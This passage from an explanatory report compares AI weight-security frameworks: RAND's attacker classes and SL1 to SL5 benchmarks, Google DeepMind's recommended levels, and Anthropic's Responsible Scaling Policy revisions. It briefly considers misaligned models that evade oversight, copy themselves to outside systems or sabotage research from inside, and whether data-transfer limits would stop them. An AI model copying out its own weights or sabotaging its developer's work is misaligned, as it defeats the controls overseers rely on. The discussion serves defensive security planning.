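| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for an insider, access | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
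| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations |

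The classes apply to individual operations rather than to the organizations behind them. The top states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A developer choosing a class therefore has to judge both how skilled an attacker is and how badly that attacker would want the developer's model.

OC3 is the most mixed class, including both a team of ten outside criminals and a single employee who has little money but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the defenses only partly overlap. A developer that chooses SL3 therefore gets both sets of measures, even if it is worried about only one of these threats.

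RAND set these headcounts and budgets before AI models could do much hacking. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, the time between finding a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. RAND's definitions can still apply because they are based on comparisons, so a lone hacker whose AI tools can match ten professionals would belong in OC3. But a system that once kept out most lone hackers might no longer do so, and its security level could fall even if the system stayed the same.

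### Five levels of protection

SL1 protects against OC1, SL2 against OC2, and so on. RAND's wording becomes more cautious toward the top of the scale. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state groups. For SL5, RAND asks only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that it would probably require help from the national security community.

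RAND doesn't put a number on "likely". Its feasibility estimates are for a single operation, and it notes that repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. For example, if a system stopped 95 percent of OC4 operations, ten independent attempts would have a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### From 38 attack vectors to a list of measures

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, which are methods that can bring an attacker closer to the weights. They range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees, compromising a supplier and seizing a building by military force. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND generally included a vector only if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully. It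 made exceptions for some newer AI-specific methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and for a few secret methods that several experts vouched for.

The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic defenses. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the attacker get the weights, even if more steps remained.

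Let f(v, k) be the score of vector v for attacker class k. RAND treated any score above 1 as feasible and placed the measures against a vector at the lowest level where that happens:

SL(v) = min { k : f(v, k) > 1 }

Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A developer aiming for SL3 can omit the measures that address only those eight, but one that expects state attackers needs them.

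The rule is cautious, since a score of 2 is enough to include a measure. But the scores are much less precise than the formula suggests, because they are rounded summaries of expert opinion and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and OC1 to OC3, but much less about spies, physical break-ins and state attackers. RAND also warns that it may have underestimated the threat, because most advanced state operations never become public.

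RAND revised the lists over several rounds with the experts instead of applying the rule mechanically, partly to make sure that a system would still be safe if one defense failed. The result is organized expert judgment, and RAND did not test it by attacking systems built to match the lists.

### What separates SL2, SL3 and SL4

RAND calls the list of measures for each level a benchmark and estimates that it is roughly the minimum a system needs. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it. Three differences show how quickly the demands grow.

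| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | On servers only, never on laptops, but staff may copy them to other servers | In a few centrally managed places, and staff can't add more | In physically separate setups with a few controlled connections |
| Staff access | The relevant development team can have direct access, using hardware security keys | Only through interfaces that make copying hard, for example by limiting how much data can leave | Through special-purpose hardware, with physical limits on how much data can leave |
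| Independent layers of defense | No set number | Two | Four |

Limits on outgoing data work because the weights are so large. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but only 400 kilobytes an hour can leave it. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 285 years. A thief might need only a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises developers to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the full size. A tenth of the model would still take more than 28 years to copy.

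At SL4, the limit on data transfer applies to every network connection, and hardware such as low-bandwidth cables enforces it. RAND suggests allowing at most about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, though it says the figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, this is 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 260 words of English, shared among everyone using that setup. A busy public service would need far more. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

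A layer of defense counts as independent if it should keep the weights safe even when every other layer has failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, RAND considers the whole system's security to have failed. SL5 calls for eight layers.

The benchmarks also contain whole federal standards. SL3 includes NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 includes the FedRAMP High standards, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. FedRAMP High is one of dozens of items in SL4, which is consistent with NIST's warning that its high baseline doesn't assume advanced attackers are already inside the network.

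### What the scale leaves to the developer

A security level describes how difficult a theft should be, not how much harm it would do. One developer might choose SL3 to protect a trade secret, and another to protect a model that could help someone build a weapon. RAND says its levels do not in themselves imply what security is required. It limits its advice to models whose weights someone has already judged critical to secure, and calls the assessment of large-scale risks to society a nascent field.

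A developer therefore needs a separate argument to decide which security level a given harm calls for, and people who accept the same scale can still disagree about the level. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recommends SL3 for the models of the time because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. The writer thinks that assurance of safety would require SL5, but that no company should adopt SL5 alone, partly because that company would face pressure from less careful rivals.

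Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* criticizes Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The company now recommends "Security Level 2+", which isn't one of RAND's five levels. Nevo objects that SL2 would not stop crime syndicates or insiders, which follows directly from RAND's definitions. Whether such a model needs protection from those attackers, however, depends on the harm they could do with it. A federal impact rating would record a judgment of that harm, but the developer would still have to decide which attackers to expect.

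### Why the benchmarks are not a compliance standard

RAND warns that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It wants security teams to use them as a starting point and adapt them. RAND's lists include no process for checking that a developer has followed them. Even at SL3, where RAND cites contractor standards, it adopts their measures but not their formal assessment. Others have since written a standard for SL5 as a set of changes to federal baselines.

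One reason for the warning is that systems differ, and a developer may reach the same goal by another route. Another is that a long list can give false comfort, since a developer might follow almost every item and still leave a poorly protected copy of the weights on a forgotten server. RAND points out that extra spending on defenses against hacking does not make up for weak defenses against bribery or break-ins. The experts also disagreed fundamentally about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

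RAND still chose to publish detailed lists. More flexible guides, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, let each organization define its own requirements, and RAND found that organizations can have very different ideas of what robust security requires. RAND considers this reasonable when a company is mainly responsible for its own losses, but a problem when poor security could hurt the wider public.

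A claim to have reached SL3 can therefore mean either that a system would probably stop an OC3 attacker, which is how RAND defines the level, or that it has the measures on the SL3 list, which is much easier to check. A developer could narrow the gap between the two by recording where it departs from the list, as agencies do when they tailor a baseline. RAND encourages developers to adapt its benchmarks but doesn't ask them to keep such a record.

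### Tampering and loss of service

RAND built the 2024 benchmarks around theft. Its list of attacks omits those such as poisoning the training data because they are less likely to be a step toward stealing weights. Some of the benchmarks' measures also protect integrity. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and the developer frequently compares its security software with a protected master copy. RAND notes that developers could extend these comparisons to protect the integrity of the wider system, but the benchmark doesn't require this.

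The benchmarks do even less for availability, and some measures reduce it. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network that holds the weights, even to fix a critical fault in a live product. RAND also rules out any backup method for recovering encryption keys, so losing a key could make a copy of the weights permanently unusable. Both measures strengthen confidentiality but make a system harder to keep running, so they would suit an archive of weights better than monitoring software that must run continuously.

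People often use the scale more broadly than RAND did. Faisal, for example, describes it as covering tampering and exploitation as well as theft. Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, wants SL5 to protect AI systems from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of a task force on SL5, gives a reason for the wider aim in the talk *Security*. If two countries are almost level in AI and models start to do much of the research, each has a much stronger motive to sabotage the other's work. A developer that follows the 2024 benchmarks would still need to show that it could detect an altered model or recover from sabotage.

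### A separate scale for research ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's method to algorithmic insights, the research ideas and techniques behind AI models. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief with the necessary computing power, data and engineers can use a stolen technique to improve every model they train afterward, whereas stolen weights give them one working model.

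Insights need a scale of their own because some of the best defenses for weights don't work for them. A transfer limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would stop someone from copying a terabyte of weights, but an important idea may fit in a paragraph. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

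The 2026 report sets five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. It identifies 44 attack vectors. Of these, 38 come from the framework for weights, some with substantial changes, and six are new:

- drawing secrets out of people in conversation
- leaks through former employees
- looking over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the workplace
- surveillance from inside it
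- poisoning training data so that a model later gives away insights

The main defense is compartmentalization, which means giving people only the information they need. At ISL2 this is an informal habit. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorized people, and ISL4 separates the compartments with cryptography. At ISL5, nobody who works in one of the top compartments may work in another, and the benchmark also includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

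A developer that wants to protect its insights also has to protect its weights, which can reveal some of the ideas used to make them. But the two assets don't need the same security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second, because it thinks the weights are more likely to be a target. If one system held both, the federal high-water mark would apply the higher rating to everything in it. RAND's approach lets the developer grade each asset separately, although both grades mainly concern confidentiality.

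Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. It shows what protecting an idea would take but doesn't recommend keeping any particular idea secret, partly because secrecy isn't always desirable. Publishing some techniques advances science and useful applications, but publishing others could make it easier to cause harm, and people strongly disagree about which techniques to keep secret. The report also doesn't estimate how much damage stealing a particular idea would do.

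The evidence behind the higher insight levels is fairly limited. Twenty experts contributed to the workshop, ten of them asynchronously, and only one had expertise in AI research. The experts disagreed most about whether strict secrecy was worth the harm to productivity and collaboration. More AI researchers would have been useful on that question.

### Where developers stand

In May 2025, Thiergart said that no public source gave the developers' current levels. She estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly toward SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, while some others were much further behind. These were her personal judgments, and she presented no evidence for them.

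*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, also without explaining how the author reached that estimate. The essay does point to some stronger measures. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it allowed only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also reported limiting how fast data could leave its network, but it enforced those limits in the network, while SL4 requires enforcing them in hardware.

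The essay also describes a lapse in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but SL3 requires suppliers that could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the developer, so the incident is some evidence that Anthropic had not fully met SL3.

The most recent estimate comes from the Financial Times. It has a stronger basis than one person's impression because it draws on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the ratings come from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Accounts of the article differ slightly. Faisal and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) puts both companies at or just below SL3, while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*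 (2026) puts both below it. If Anthropic is right that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems, they would have struggled to check many of the SL3 measures, such as how many employees can copy the weights.

All three estimates are close to SL3, but they may not be independent, since people in this small field are likely to share information. Thiergart and the essay both define SL3 by the attackers it should stop, and it is harder to check whether a developer can stop those attackers than whether it has the measures on RAND's list.

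There is less doubt about SL5, the top of the scale. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at frontier developers do not reach it. Nevo estimates that reliable protection from hostile states is years away and that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo doubts that companies will reach SL5 without the government, because competition discourages any one of them from spending heavily on security and much of the harm from a theft would fall on others.

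## Google DeepMind's recommended level for each capability

Developers using RAND's scale must decide which security level each capability calls for. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommends a level for each of five capability thresholds. The current version is 3.1, from April 17, 2026, which was still the newest in late September according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

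Google DeepMind introduced the framework in May 2024 and added the recommended levels in version 2.0, in February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) said the levels would help identify where it most needed to prevent the theft of weights. Until version 3.1, the framework recommended RAND's SL2 for the three capabilities that people could misuse. It now recommends "Security Level 2+" for them.

### Five thresholds and three levels

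"Uplift" in the first two thresholds means the extra help a model gives someone.

| Capability threshold | What the model does | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
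| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Acceleration of AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Full automation of AI research | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | 4 |

Google describes each level as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and says its own security may commonly be stronger.

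The wording of the two research thresholds could delay the stronger protection. A model reaches the first only after people have used it to speed up AI progress, and by then it has been worth stealing for some time. Google's early alerts reduce this problem, and Google may strengthen security before a model reaches a threshold. The second threshold depends on cost, so a model that could replace the researchers at three times their cost would not meet it, although a government that stole the model might be willing to pay that much.

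Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Google was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. This suggests the model had not reached the threshold for level 3.

Version 3.1 also introduced two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the possibility that they could significantly undermine human control. Neither has a recommended security level, so Google has to judge case by case whether a model's security is adequate.

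*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, objects that Google doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm in practice. For weapons, that difference is all that separates the lower threshold from the one that calls for level 2+. The federal definitions would not help much in telling the two apart, because they rate any loss of life as high impact.

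### Four factors behind each recommendation

Google justifies each level in a few sentences, which draw on up to four factors.

| Capability | Severity of harm | Likely attackers | Society's defenses | Cost to innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | A leak could be "highly damaging" | People unlikely to be as capable as RAND's OC3 | Hard to build for some of these weapons | Not mentioned |
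| Cyber uplift | Severe | Possibly well-resourced states | Automated defense and social adaptation | Counts against a higher level |
| Manipulation | Severe, but slower to unfold | Not mentioned | Social defenses are viable | Counts against expensive measures |
| Research acceleration | Could weaken society's ability to govern AI, perhaps for a long time | Anyone seeking more powerful models | Theft could make it harder for society to adapt | Counts against expensive measures |
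| Research automation | Could be catastrophic | Anyone with enough computing power, or AI systems themselves | Possibly none that work | Worth accepting |

Google argues against a higher level for weapons because the people likely to use the model for them couldn't easily steal it. Google considers only thieves who would use the model themselves, and doesn't discuss the possibility that a more capable criminal group could steal the weights and publish or sell them. The people Google is worried about could then get a copy without breaking into anything.

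Google's recommendation of 2+ for cyber is harder to reconcile with RAND's scale. Google says that well-resourced state actors might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, and RAND's scale calls for SL4 to stop most standard operations by leading state groups. But Google expects automated defenses and changes in people's behavior to limit the damage after a theft, and concludes that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

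This could be reasonable, since defenders can use similar models to find and repair flaws, but it depends on how quickly they can do so. Google doesn't estimate how long that would take or how much harm an attacker could do in the meantime.

Google makes a similar argument about manipulation. It expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself, so it doesn't want security measures that would substantially slow innovation. It also says research on this danger is at an early stage and that the threshold may change substantially.

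Someone who stole a model that accelerates AI research could use it to develop more powerful models, so Google recommends level 3. One reason it doesn't recommend a higher level is that it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows, which makes the weights less valuable on their own. If so, the workflows are also worth stealing, but Google's recommended levels apply only to weights.

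Full automation is the only case where Google accepts substantial harm to innovation. It says such models need "exceptional security", but doesn't explain why it chose SL4 over SL5. A model that could replace whole research teams would be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that SL5 is meant to stop. Google may have chosen SL4 partly for feasibility, since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

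Google weighs harm, attackers and costs together, whereas a federal agency rates the harm before considering the other two. Google's approach lets it fit the level to a particular danger, but the label "2+" doesn't show which factor was decisive. If AI tools let ordinary criminals attack as capably as an OC3 group, the argument for 2+ would weaken for weapons but hardly change for manipulation. Rating each factor separately would make it easier for Google to see which recommendations to revisit.

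### What Security Level 2+ adds

Google defines 2+ as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state. It gives these examples:

- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes, or isolated environments, for processing untrusted inputs
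- simulated attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries, including advanced persistent threats
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

RAND's SL3 covers the same attackers, so 2+ has nearly the same aim and partly meets Nevo's objection to SL2. But Google says only that the extra measures "address risks from" these attackers, a weaker claim than RAND's "likely thwart".

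Google also leaves some of the most direct obstacles to insider theft for level 3. Its examples for that level include measures to prevent anyone from getting access alone and to stop data from leaving the network. A developer at level 2+ might therefore screen and monitor its employees carefully but still let one of them reach the weights without a colleague's approval.

It is hard to tell how much 2+ changes at Google. Elsewhere in the framework, Google lists background checks among the baseline controls it already uses to prevent employees from misusing its models, so at least one of the "additional" measures isn't new there. The GovAI review still calls the higher standard especially valuable, because people increasingly recognize insiders as a serious risk to AI companies.

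Google adopts RAND's goals and principles for every level, but not its benchmarks. It cites RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a compliance standard, and expects the right measures to change as research on AI security advances. This is consistent with RAND's advice to adapt the lists. However, outsiders can't check whether Google meets a level by comparing its security with RAND's list, and Google provides only examples in its place. Google tests its security infrastructure by simulating break-ins, but does not commit in the framework to publishing the results.

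### Theft, tampering and misaligned models

When Google DeepMind announced version 2.0, it described security measures as a way to prevent the theft of weights. Version 3.1 also covers unauthorized modification, but it recommends a single security level for both dangers at each threshold. Only the rationale for weapons mentions modification. Because RAND designed its benchmarks around theft, a developer can't tell from the recommended level how reliably it should be able to detect an altered model or restore the original.

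Google's main worry about modification is that an intruder could remove a model's safeguards, but an intruder might also want to sabotage the model's answers to its legitimate users. The harm would then depend on who relies on the model and for what. For example, if a developer used a model to automate AI research, an intruder could alter it to put hidden flaws into its successors. A separate level for integrity would let the developer require more protection against tampering without also tightening every measure against theft.

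Google wants the same levels to protect against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend and might try to copy themselves to outside systems. In a footnote, Google acknowledges that RAND did not specifically design its scale for research automation and misalignment, but says it uses the scale because RAND's work is "the most useful reference in this area".

Some of RAND's measures, such as limits on how much data can leave a server, would work against a model as well as a human thief. But a misaligned model would already be running inside the developer's network, and the developer might be using it to write security software. A developer can't tell from RAND's definitions of SL3 and SL4 whether its security would hold in that situation.

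### Other ways to accept a model

Google can accept a model that has reached a threshold but whose security is below the recommended level in two cases. It can judge that the security is adequate anyway, for example because it matches or exceeds the protection of other models with similar capabilities or risks. It can also judge that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

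Google considers other models because stronger security has limited benefit if people can already get similar capabilities from a less protected model. It also says its recommendations will be effective only if the entire field applies them. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". The drawback of considering other models is that two developers at SL2 could each cite the other as a reason not to move to 2+.

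Federal agencies can also depart from their starting point, but under stricter rules.

| | Federal tailoring | Google's alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | Individual controls | The whole recommended level |
| Accepted reasons | The system's functions, technology, mission and risks, with some allowance for cost | Similar security elsewhere, the benefits of open release, or another judgment that security is adequate |
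| Substitutes | Comparable protection where the agency still needs it | None specified |
| Written record | A reason for each control the agency removes | None specified for security |
| Approval | The officials responsible for the system | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" for deployments |

An agency can't justify removing a control by pointing out that another agency doesn't use it. Open release has a closer federal equivalent in a change of rating, which is separate from tailoring. Once an agency decides to publish information, the rating changes because the information no longer needs confidentiality. The agency must still protect the integrity and availability of its own copy.

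Google already has a suitable format for recording departures from its recommended security levels. Before it deploys a model that has reached one of the five main thresholds, it prepares a safety case, an explanation of why the severe risks are acceptable that others can assess. The framework ties this requirement to deployment safeguards. If Google extended the requirement to security, it would have to explain why a model with weaker protection than recommended was safe enough to keep developing.

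The GovAI review criticizes the governance section of Google's framework for not identifying who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but it doesn't specify when or what information they would get. Google only partly addresses such concerns by acknowledging that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. This subjectivity is a good reason to allow exceptions, but it also makes a written record more important.

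### A model that crosses several thresholds

Google assesses each danger separately, as the main headings of its Gemini 4 Argon report show. The framework has no explicit rule for choosing a security level when a model crosses more than one threshold.

The most natural reading is that the highest level applies. If each recommendation is a minimum for any model that reaches the threshold, a model that reaches several has to satisfy them all. Google also notes that level 3 may include the measures for 2+, and level 4 those for both. Let T be the set of thresholds a model has reached and R(t) the recommended level for threshold t. The model's level would then be

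L = max { R(t) : t in T }

A model that had reached both the cyber and full automation thresholds would need level 4. This is an inference from the text, and Google doesn't use the term "high-water mark."

Taking the maximum has less of a downside here than in the federal method, where an agency may protect a system's availability more strongly than necessary because its data is confidential. Google's thresholds all concern the same weights, so a developer can't guard them at level 2+ against one kind of misuse and at level 4 against another.

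The maximum could be too low when a model has several dangerous capabilities. A model that crosses the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds would stay at 2+, even though its theft could cause more kinds of harm and more attackers would want the weights. A state might also steal the model for its cyber abilities and then fail to secure its copy, letting people who couldn't have stolen the original use it to build weapons. Federal officials can raise a rating when pieces of information become more sensitive in combination. Google allows for stricter security than it recommends but doesn't specify when a combination of capabilities would require it.

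## Anthropic's move from fixed safety levels to case-by-case arguments

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was closer to the federal baselines than Google's scheme is, because it matched rising capabilities with increasingly strict sets of safeguards. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In 2026 it stopped specifying sets of safeguards for future models, and it now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. It also separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

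### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic first used the term AI Safety Level, or ASL, for both a set of safeguards and the models that needed it. From version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, an ASL described only the safeguards, and a capability threshold determined when a model needed more protection. Security and deployment safeguards had separate standards, so reaching a threshold could require more of one without more of the other.

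Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has four thresholds. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states | ASL-4 expected |
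| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 |

Only ASL-2 and ASL-3 had much detail. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left the higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

### What the ASL-3 Security Standard required

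Anthropic designed its ASL-2 security to stop most opportunistic attackers. Like a short federal baseline, the standard listed measures such as supplier reviews, visitor logs, disk encryption and outside audits.

ASL-3 was less like a baseline. In the 2024 revision, Anthropic replaced its specific ASL-3 safeguards with the goal of being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The attackers in scope included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programs that specifically target the company, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources. It expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm. ASL-3 therefore combined judgments about attackers and harm, whereas RAND's SL3 is only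 about attackers.

To meet the standard, Anthropic had to do four things:

- identify the likely attackers, the assets they would want and the routes they might take
- align its controls with established security frameworks, and extend them where necessary
- plan audits, including independent tests by expert hackers
- document how it would meet the same criteria on a partner's systems

Anthropic would follow several frameworks "where appropriate", including NIST's catalog of controls, so no particular control in the catalog was compulsory. One of the few numbers in the standard was the share of employees Anthropic expected would need to work on security or closely related tasks, which was 5 to 10 percent.

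Anthropic listed the specific controls in a separate plan from October 2024. It intended to require several people to approve access to the weights, allow only approved software on staff computers, plant fake weights as traps and sweep its offices for listening devices. The approval rule goes beyond NIST's high baseline. But Anthropic called the plan non-binding, so outsiders could not hold the company to it.

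### Activating ASL-3 under uncertainty

Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic. To keep a model at ASL-2, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. It had to map the ways someone could use the model to cause harm, test whether the model had the necessary skills, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. It also had to test versions of the model without trained refusals, since a thief could remove the refusals. If it couldn't make a convincing case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

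In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 under this rule. It could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, though it had not established that it had. Anthropic later called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

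Under the policy, if Anthropic needed ASL-3 security and didn't have it, the company could use a simpler substitute that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Such a substitute resembles a federal compensating control. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights. The company also promised not to train an equally capable model until it met the standard.

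### The exclusion of insiders

Shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. Employees therefore stayed among the attackers in scope only if their jobs gave them no route to the weights.

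Anthropic defended the change separately for its two ASL-3 thresholds. At CBRN-3, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that too few employees could steal the weights to significantly affect the risk. At AI R&D-4, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside, which generally doesn't require stealing the weights.

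In federal terms, theft threatens confidentiality and sabotage threatens integrity, while a jailbreak is mainly a problem for deployment safeguards. Anthropic was in effect saying that the confidentiality of these models mattered less than ASL-3 had implied, because the worst harms would come from something other than theft.

If Anthropic had rated the security objectives separately, it would have had to ask which insiders threaten integrity. An employee with access to the weights may be able to alter them as well as copy them. Version 2.2 excludes such employees from the security standard altogether, although Anthropic's argument for excluding them concerns only theft. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic also had to explain how it was managing the risk from misaligned models, but this requirement did not cover employees deliberately tampering with a model.

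The argument about jailbreaks also has a weakness, because it compares how likely jailbreaks and weight theft are but not how long their effects last. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to detect and fix jailbreaks quickly, but a single disloyal employee could leak the weights permanently. As Anthropic gets better at stopping jailbreaks, theft makes up a larger share of the remaining risk.

The exclusion also made ASL-3 weaker in one respect than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders with access.

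Anthropic changed the ASL-3 standard just before having to meet it. It published its reasons, and changing a standard is reasonable when the threats change. But when a federal agency removes a control through tailoring, the control stays in the published baseline. Anthropic changed the standard itself, so after the revision a company could comply fully with ASL-3 without doing anything about sophisticated insiders.

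### Arguments in place of control lists

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding another threshold, AI R&D-4, hard to judge. On February 10, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped AI R&D-4.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the higher ASLs alone. It chose not to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet because it thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

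Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, had helped develop the original idea of such policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that one aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards by tying particular capabilities to particular protections. But according to Williams and Freund's review on the GovAI blog, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic came to think that this arrangement also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive measures or even a pause.

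Anthropic still uses the term ASL for protections it already has. For future capabilities, it now considers a specific list of controls "overly rigid". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead describes what a developer should be able to argue, and which attackers the argument should cover. The policy lists safeguards in two columns, one for Anthropic's own plans and one for its recommendations to the industry.

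| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Security recommended for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly RAND SL4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and behavior, its monitoring and the risk | Internal restrictions, code review and monitoring |
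| Automated research in key fields | Security research, detailed logs, alignment tests and reports | Roughly RAND SL4, plus protection from insiders |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. Even the recommendation of SL4, which should stop most standard operations by leading state groups, is conditional, because the appropriate level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety agreement. Parties to such an agreement would not have to treat one another as threats, so a treaty could lower the recommended security even if the model stayed the same, whereas a federal impact rating would not change.

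Anthropic's recommendations for automated research cover the insiders it excluded in 2025. Anthropic says a developer should be able to show that even malicious staff with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It mentions unauthorized changes to models as well as theft, and treats misaligned models as a separate problem. This comes closer to considering each security objective separately than the single ASL-3 standard did.

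### A threshold with three definitions

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0. As of December 2, 2026, when its policy page was last updated, the newest version was 3.4, from July. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's policy, request external reviews. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel weapons.

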